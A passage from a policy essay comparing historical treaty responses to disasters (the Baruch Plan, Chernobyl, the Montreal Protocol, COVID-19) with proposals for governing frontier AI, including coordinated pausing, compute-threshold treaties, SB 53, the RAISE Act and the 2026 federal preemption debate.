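The most ambitious proposal came in June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The American envoy Bernard Baruch called for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, inspect every country and punish violators, with no government able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

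The American and Soviet governments both understood what an atomic bomb could do. They disagreed because only the United States had the bomb, so any order of disarmament and inspections would leave one of them exposed. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore good evidence against the simple claim that rivals agree once they are frightened enough.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident frightened Americans badly but released little radiation and harmed no other country. It led to stricter American regulation, and the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect and compare its own plants. Other countries studied the accident but did not negotiate a treaty. The industry body had international influence only after Chernobyl, when nuclear operators around the world modeled a similar association on it.

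Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but governments settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015. This was perhaps partly because the accident exposed no gap as obvious as the lack of a duty to warn neighbouring countries in 1986. Countries with old reactors would also have had to pay for changes.

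The response to COVID-19 was slower still. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, its members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement, and they adopted one in May 2025. The agreement has no direct enforcement, the United States stayed out, and members postponed the rules on sharing disease samples. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues put excess deaths from the pandemic at between 19 and 36 million. They blame the weak response on disputes over where the virus came from, distrust of experts, and governments that put their own vaccine supplies first.

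Chernobyl killed far fewer people than COVID-19 and led to binding conventions in five months. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how quickly governments will agree, partly because a duty to report an accident is much easier to accept than a duty to share vaccines.

### The ozone layer before the hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. They predicted that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause cancer, but nobody had yet observed this loss of ozone.

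Alarm about ozone loss rose quickly in the United States, which banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. European governments did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and the other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone. The alarm then faded as US National Academy of Sciences reports in the early 1980s lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%.

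Governments signed the Vienna Convention during this lull, in March 1985. Article 2 (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985) obliges each country to take "appropriate measures" according to its means and capabilities, and to control activities "should it be found" that they damage the ozone layer. The convention sets no figure or deadline for cutting CFCs, so a government could comply by doing research and exchanging information.

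A separate resolution mattered more. Negotiators had failed to finish a protocol on CFCs in time for the Vienna conference, so they agreed to continue the work. The resolution, included in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), called for a working group, a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and a conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". Negotiators adopted the protocol that year.

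| | March 1985 | September 1987 | June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Theory and computer models | The same, plus an unexplained hole over Antarctica | Measurements linking ozone loss to chlorine |
| Substitutes for CFCs | Identified, then shelved | DuPont had resumed research | New factories close to production |
| DuPont's position | Against further limits | For international limits | Planning to stop making CFCs |
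| What governments agreed | Research and cooperation | Rich countries halve the main CFCs by 1999 | End production by 2000 |

### What the ozone hole changed

Two months after the Vienna Convention was signed, British scientists reported in *Nature* that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their computers rejected readings so far below the models' lower limit.

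Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalled in testimony to the US Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly that did not fit the theory and might have had natural causes (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick, 2005). He described the protocol as preventive action against a danger that nobody had yet proved. His account differs from the popular one in EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, in which scientists and world leaders "sprang into action" after the hole was discovered.

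Benedick was presenting the treaty as a model for acting on incomplete evidence, so he had some reason to play down the ozone hole's influence. His colleague Robert Reinstein, in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, called the hole's discovery one of the big events affecting the negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe reconcile the two accounts by calling the hole a political trigger rather than a scientific one. It frightened the public in a way that the slow decline in average ozone levels had not, even while scientists were still arguing about its cause.

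Governments had set 1987 as their target before anyone published the discovery of the ozone hole, so the hole cannot explain why they met that year. DuPont's scientists based their June 1986 assessment on models like those of the World Meteorological Organization, not on the hole. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont concluded only that production should stop growing, whereas governments agreed to a 50% cut. Public alarm over the hole may explain some of the difference.

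The years after Montreal provide stronger evidence that alarm changes an agreement. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible for both this loss and the ozone hole. Within a week DuPont's management had decided to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and later brought the date forward to 1996. Because the treaty was already in place with many of the same members, new evidence explains these changes more convincingly than it explains the 1987 agreement. DuPont still had mixed motives. Its officials expected the findings to bring stricter rules, and one vice-president wanted the company to get the credit for moving first.

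### Substitutes and the interests of producers

When governments signed the weak text of 1985, DuPont had identified substitutes but was not developing them. Dialogue Earth dates the company's discovery of HFC-134a as a replacement to 1976 and its patent on a way of making it to 1980. But the substitutes DuPont had found were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. This history complicates accounts of the protocol, which sometimes say that it succeeded because DuPont already had profitable substitutes.

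By 1986 DuPont had reason to think that governments would create a market for CFC substitutes. Ordinary CFCs had become barely profitable, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would pay that price only if regulation took the cheaper CFCs off the market. DuPont also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs without Europe, as it had in 1978. An international limit would bind its European competitors too.

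The protocol then sped up the search for substitutes. DuPont spent more than $30 million on the search in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Falkner calls the 1987 deal partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and argues that companies' technical decisions did much to determine how fast governments could tighten it. Some companies that used CFCs moved faster than the chemical firms. AT&T, for instance, helped develop a circuit-board cleaner from citrus fruit.

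Substitutes explain the 1990 phase-out better than they explain the 1987 protocol. In 1987 the prospect of selling substitutes led the largest opponent of regulation to support it, but the best available technology still could not meet some of the targets.

### What the weak convention contributed

DeSombre (2000) argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that starting with a weak convention produced a stronger and earlier agreement than waiting until governments were ready for serious cuts would have. This is the best historical argument for signing early. Governments that disagreed about the danger could still agree to study it together, and their negotiators were already at work when the ozone hole appeared.

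The convention's legal duties can't have contributed much, because it did not take effect until September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol. The resolution, with its working group and target date, helped more. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, might have kept the talks going without either, since its experts had been drafting a protocol before Vienna. The convention probably saved some time, though nobody can say how much.

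The resolution probably explains the date, while the ozone hole and DuPont's change of position together probably explain why a strong text was possible by then. These two causes are hard to separate, because public alarm made American regulation more likely, and the threat of regulation led DuPont to change its position.

### How deep the Montreal Protocol was

Halving production of the main CFCs fell short of what American officials thought the ozone layer needed, even allowing for the growth it would have prevented. If production would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it would have been about 47% higher in 1999 than in 1986, so halving the 1986 level would leave it 66% below where it was heading. The officials thought an immediate cut of 85% was needed just to stop chlorine from building up.

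But governments might have cut CFCs anyway. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that the United States expected to gain so much from fewer skin cancers and other benefits that the cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country made them. In the two-company game, the United States was like a company with L above 1,500, which paces whatever its rival does. Sunstein contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States never joined. Prominent studies suggested that the protocol would leave the country worse off.

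Economists have also tried to measure the protocol's depth from emissions. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts in the late 1980s. They concluded that countries were behaving as they would have without cooperating. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that much of their emissions data was estimated, and that the estimates overstated the cuts compared with countries' reports to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only the data used in the original study. This is a fair defence of the study as an account of what governments thought they were doing, but the protocol's depth depends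 on what they actually did. The dispute is also about the early cuts, so it is little help in judging the phase-out that followed.

Governments fought over who would gain, even with a large shared interest. Reinstein recalled that the European Community exported about 40% of its CFCs and wanted to limit only production. Its companies could then have met demand at home by exporting less, leaving importing countries short. The United States wanted to limit consumption, and they settled on limiting both. The AI companies' argument over perplexity and test scores is similar because each measure leaves some companies more room than others.

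The protocol also gave countries reasons to join and stay. Members would stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and could restrict trade in products containing CFCs. Poorer countries got ten extra years to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Reinstein said members never had to impose the trade penalties because everyone eventually joined. The protocol had enforcement and its main opponents' interests had changed, which is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect of a deep treaty that lasts.

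### Five conditions for a warning shot to produce a treaty

A comparison of past disasters, written with AI in mind, proposes five conditions that make a treaty more likely after a warning shot. An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together should already exist. The cause of the event should be clear, and the harm should cross borders. Governments' incentives should be aligned, and a workable solution should be ready. Applied to the cases here, with some rough judgements, the conditions give the following results:

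| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Solution ready | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | New and untried | Yes | Threatened | No | Untested plan | No |
| Cuban missile crisis | Existing talks | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until after signing | Threatened | By 1987 | Partly | Yes |
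| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, after five years |

The ozone hole shows that a clear cause isn't essential, because governments signed a treaty while scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole. Fukushima shows that an institution, a clear cause and a ready solution aren't enough for governments to agree. Aligned political incentives fit the results best, but they are the least useful condition for prediction, because observers usually find out whether governments' incentives were aligned by seeing whether they agreed.

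Wilkinson and colleagues set a stricter standard for harm. They think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it hits all the major powers equally, as the 2007–08 banking crisis roughly did. Chernobyl did not meet that standard but still led to conventions, though these were less demanding than the banking rules. Wilkinson and colleagues' closest case to AI is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in one day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little changed internationally, which they attribute to the lack of any institution with authority over the problem.

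AI is in a similar position. The Hugging Face break-in had a fairly clear cause, but no international body was in place to negotiate a treaty in response.

### How much these cases can prove

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only seven events, so it can't show which conditions matter most or whether one can make up for another. The conditions also came from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, so their fit with those four events doesn't test them. Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis are somewhat better tests, and both fit, but mainly through political alignment.

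Because people remember famous treaties and disasters, a list like this one is also less likely to include little-known agreements that governments signed early and kept, or early drafts that never became treaties. Adding more of either could change the score.

A treaty signed before a disaster is not necessarily early, because governments may already be alarmed about the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union had feared nuclear war for years when they signed the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, so they may already have shared some urgency. The weak ozone convention came eleven years after the first warning, when alarm had fallen, so it is a better example of a treaty signed between two periods of alarm than of one signed before any.

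These cases rule out the strongest versions of both claims. Governments have reached agreements without a disaster, and some of those agreements have held for more than half a century. Fear of a catastrophe did not lead the United States and the Soviet Union to agree in 1946. The cases are still consistent with a weaker version of the timing claim, since the hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the ozone phase-out all came soon after something frightening. The evidence for the weakness claim is thinner, because the early treaties that failed were weapons promises that a government could see an advantage in breaking, while the later ones that held mostly required little or were easy to check.

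A treaty to protect the ozone layer was easier to reach than one on AI for several reasons. DuPont could stop selling one chemical and earn more from another, whereas an AI company that slows down has no obvious replacement for the model it did not build. CFCs were also a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so customers barely noticed the change. Governments could count the tonnes that a few large factories produced, but AI training is harder to monitor because, as in biological research, the same building can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. The United States is also ahead in AI and fears losing its lead to China, so the Baruch Plan may be a closer precedent than the Montreal Protocol.

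The ozone negotiators also had more time. Twenty-two years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the final deadline for rich countries to stop producing the main CFCs, and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to correct a first agreement that was too weak. Even so, the warning came late, because chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect before the ozone there began to collapse.

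## Ways to make an early commitment last

The weak 1985 ozone convention was worth signing mainly because an accompanying resolution set a date for negotiating a stronger agreement. An early AI commitment could last in a similar way if the parties agree now on what each must do once the danger becomes clear. It could also last if a legislature makes it law, so that a company can't drop it on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

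### Agreeing now to pause later

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the research institute GovAI worked out how developers could commit to a future pause. Their scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
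3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models pass a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a company that found a danger would have stopped alone. Under a shared commitment to pause, its rivals stop too, so it loses less by looking hard for dangers. But a rival stops only if its models are similar, and one that is further behind could keep working and catch up. Alaga and Schuett noticed a related problem. When developers use different auditors, a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause.

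Who decides when to pause and resume depends on which of four versions the developers choose. In the first, pausing is voluntary, so each developer judges its own models and the only check is public pressure. In the second, the developers sign a contract under which an outside body runs the tests, the developers decide together when to resume, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes. In the third, one auditor tests all the developers' models and gives permission to resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and a regulator decides.

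Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor was close to the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. But they expected companies to hesitate to give one auditor so much power. A company that thinks the auditor is wrong also has a less obvious way to appeal than under the contract.

The contract has a weakness too, because a developer can pay the penalty and keep racing. In the two-company game, a company at L = 300 gains 12 by racing while its rival paces, so a fine of 15 is enough to stop it. If the prize doubles and nothing else changes, the company gains 42 by racing, and the same fine is far too small. A contract signed early would therefore need a penalty that grows with the industry.

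The scheme also doesn't specify how bad a test result has to be before everyone stops. Alaga and Schuett called this one of the scheme's most important and difficult parts. Rivals who stood to lose months of work would have good reason to argue about results as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's biology tests.

### Treaties with a trigger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty under which unclear evidence would count against the developer. A training run that used more than a set amount of computing power would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they weren't, the treaty's member states would make sure that development paused.

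The compute trigger is fairly easy to check, but its level is disputed. Scholefield and colleagues left the choice to the institutes, and the proposals they reviewed put the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The judgement about risk is harder to check, and their outline has no procedure for a state that disputes it. An institute might also get full access only to models built in its own country. The United States and China would then each judge their own models, and each would have to accept the other's word or find some way to verify it.

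The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone further by drafting a whole treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

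The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no trigger. They accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and they wrote it so that leaders would have something to negotiate from if they became alarmed. That could save time, but a draft also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's limit. At that rate, a training run within the limit could match it about 15 months after its release, by the spring of 2026. The longer governments wait, the lower they would have to set the limit to get the same protection.

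Once the treaty was in force, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide whether anyone had broken it. A government that suspected a violation would notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. But it could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations. It also authorises sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, which may be the provision governments would find hardest to accept.

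The paper also outlines a gradual route to the full treaty, starting with joint declarations and chip tracking, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later setting binding limits. The US-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons and the incident channel of September 2026 seem to belong to the early stages. However, nothing in those stages obliges a government to go on to the next one, and the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds failed because of the same gap.

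### Agreeing on how a limit ends

Governments may be more willing to sign a limit if they know how they can get out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines ways to decide when an agreed cap on training compute should be raised or lifted. It judges each by whether it shows accurately, even when companies try to game it, that the danger has fallen, how easily everyone can verify it, how much freedom it leaves each state, and whether earlier treaties provide a good precedent.

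| What would relax the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
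| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check but doesn't measure progress on safety, which is what matters. Nobody has agreed how to measure that progress, so Finke recommends starting the limit at once and setting its exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would need the parties' agreement. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

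This reverses the order used for ozone, where governments began with research and added limits later. It suits a danger that grows quickly, but a government that wants to race could simply reject every proposed condition until the five years run out. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of parties could be enough, though the United States and China would presumably both insist on being in it.

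A state could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to catch up, and four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. The paper doesn't cover what happens if other members think the stated reason is false. Such a dispute is quite likely, since many governments still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The institute's much stricter draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a country give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

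No government or group of companies has adopted any of these schemes, so their value is hard to judge. They would save rivals from having to design an agreement during a crisis, but the rivals would still have to comply with it. Each scheme also relies on a judgement that the losing party will want to contest.

### How safety frameworks became law

Safety frameworks have made more progress through legislatures. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all adopted the idea that a developer should have a safety framework.

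| | Legal status in early December 2026 | Who sets the danger thresholds | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The company | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 | The company, under EU supervision | Signatories promise not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable |

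California and New York both considered stricter rules first. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. New York's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2025, but the version Governor Hochul agreed to omitted it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

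SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that released a model without its safety document, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now risk a penalty. But a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and the law gave California no power to stop it. SB 53 therefore enforces the conduct test but not the text test. It may also discourage bold promises, because a company can now be fined for breaking them.

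The penalties are small, too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and the large developers its law covers earn more than $500 million a year, so one fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The EU code also comes closest to a legal duty to pause, although each company still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. A company that doesn't sign the code can try to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

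When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said that it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on any. By 2026 the federal government was considering its own rules, some of which would replace the states'.

### The fight over overriding state law

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported objections from the states with the strongest AI laws. Supporters of an override argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in different states. Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress hasn't. The main question is whether Congress would replace the state laws with something stronger.

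In early June OpenAI proposed a federal system for frontier AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal described how it would override state laws in far more detail than it described the tests and thresholds meant to replace those laws.

About two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would let states keep regulating how people use AI but bar them for three years from regulating how companies build it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, 2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock considered it the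 best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought its override of state law was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

That month, Anthropic argued that Congress should leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). The company also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

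Anthropic was privately showing congressional offices a weaker bill. Politico published it on 16 October, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarised the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then the department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other federal agency could act by itself. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

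Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim and other critics compared the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced over the summer. Bullock was more favourable in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and better than FRONTIER on auditors' access, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He pointed out that someone who took safety seriously might still limit those powers if they feared a president would use them against a company he disliked.

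That is a good reason to involve a judge but a much weaker one to require imminent danger. If capabilities rise as gradually as Anthropic has said, the government might never be able to show when the danger became imminent. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, and a court might well have decided that the models behind it didn't meet the standard.

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He compared a narrow override with federal law on nuclear safety, and promised new wording that would give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that companies can shut down their models. He also said that some of the ideas in Amodei's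 September essay were too new for Anthropic to have put into legal language.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei set out what he thought a federal law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
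- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced.

The last of these resembles the promise that Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would apply to every frontier developer and no company could delete it. How well it worked would still depend largely on who set the thresholds and how clear they were.

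According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented the five as a minimum and opposed a broad override of state law. Some legislators want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that the main reason was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If so, one researcher's public alarm did more to start a bill than three years of company frameworks had. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December.

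### What a new government can undo

A legal duty can also end sooner than a voluntary promise. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 formally remained in place.

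An executive order is the weakest kind of government rule because the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump's order on AI safety and cybersecurity, which he signed shortly before the House draft appeared (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)), could be canceled this way. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, though a hostile administration can enforce it half-heartedly. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so its enforcement doesn't depend on the president, but Congress could override it.

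New York's RAISE Act is the state law most exposed to a federal override. Before the midterm elections, thezvi warned that the outgoing Congress might try to override state laws in its last weeks. If it did so before 1 January, New York's developers would be freed from the act's main duties before these had applied to anyone.
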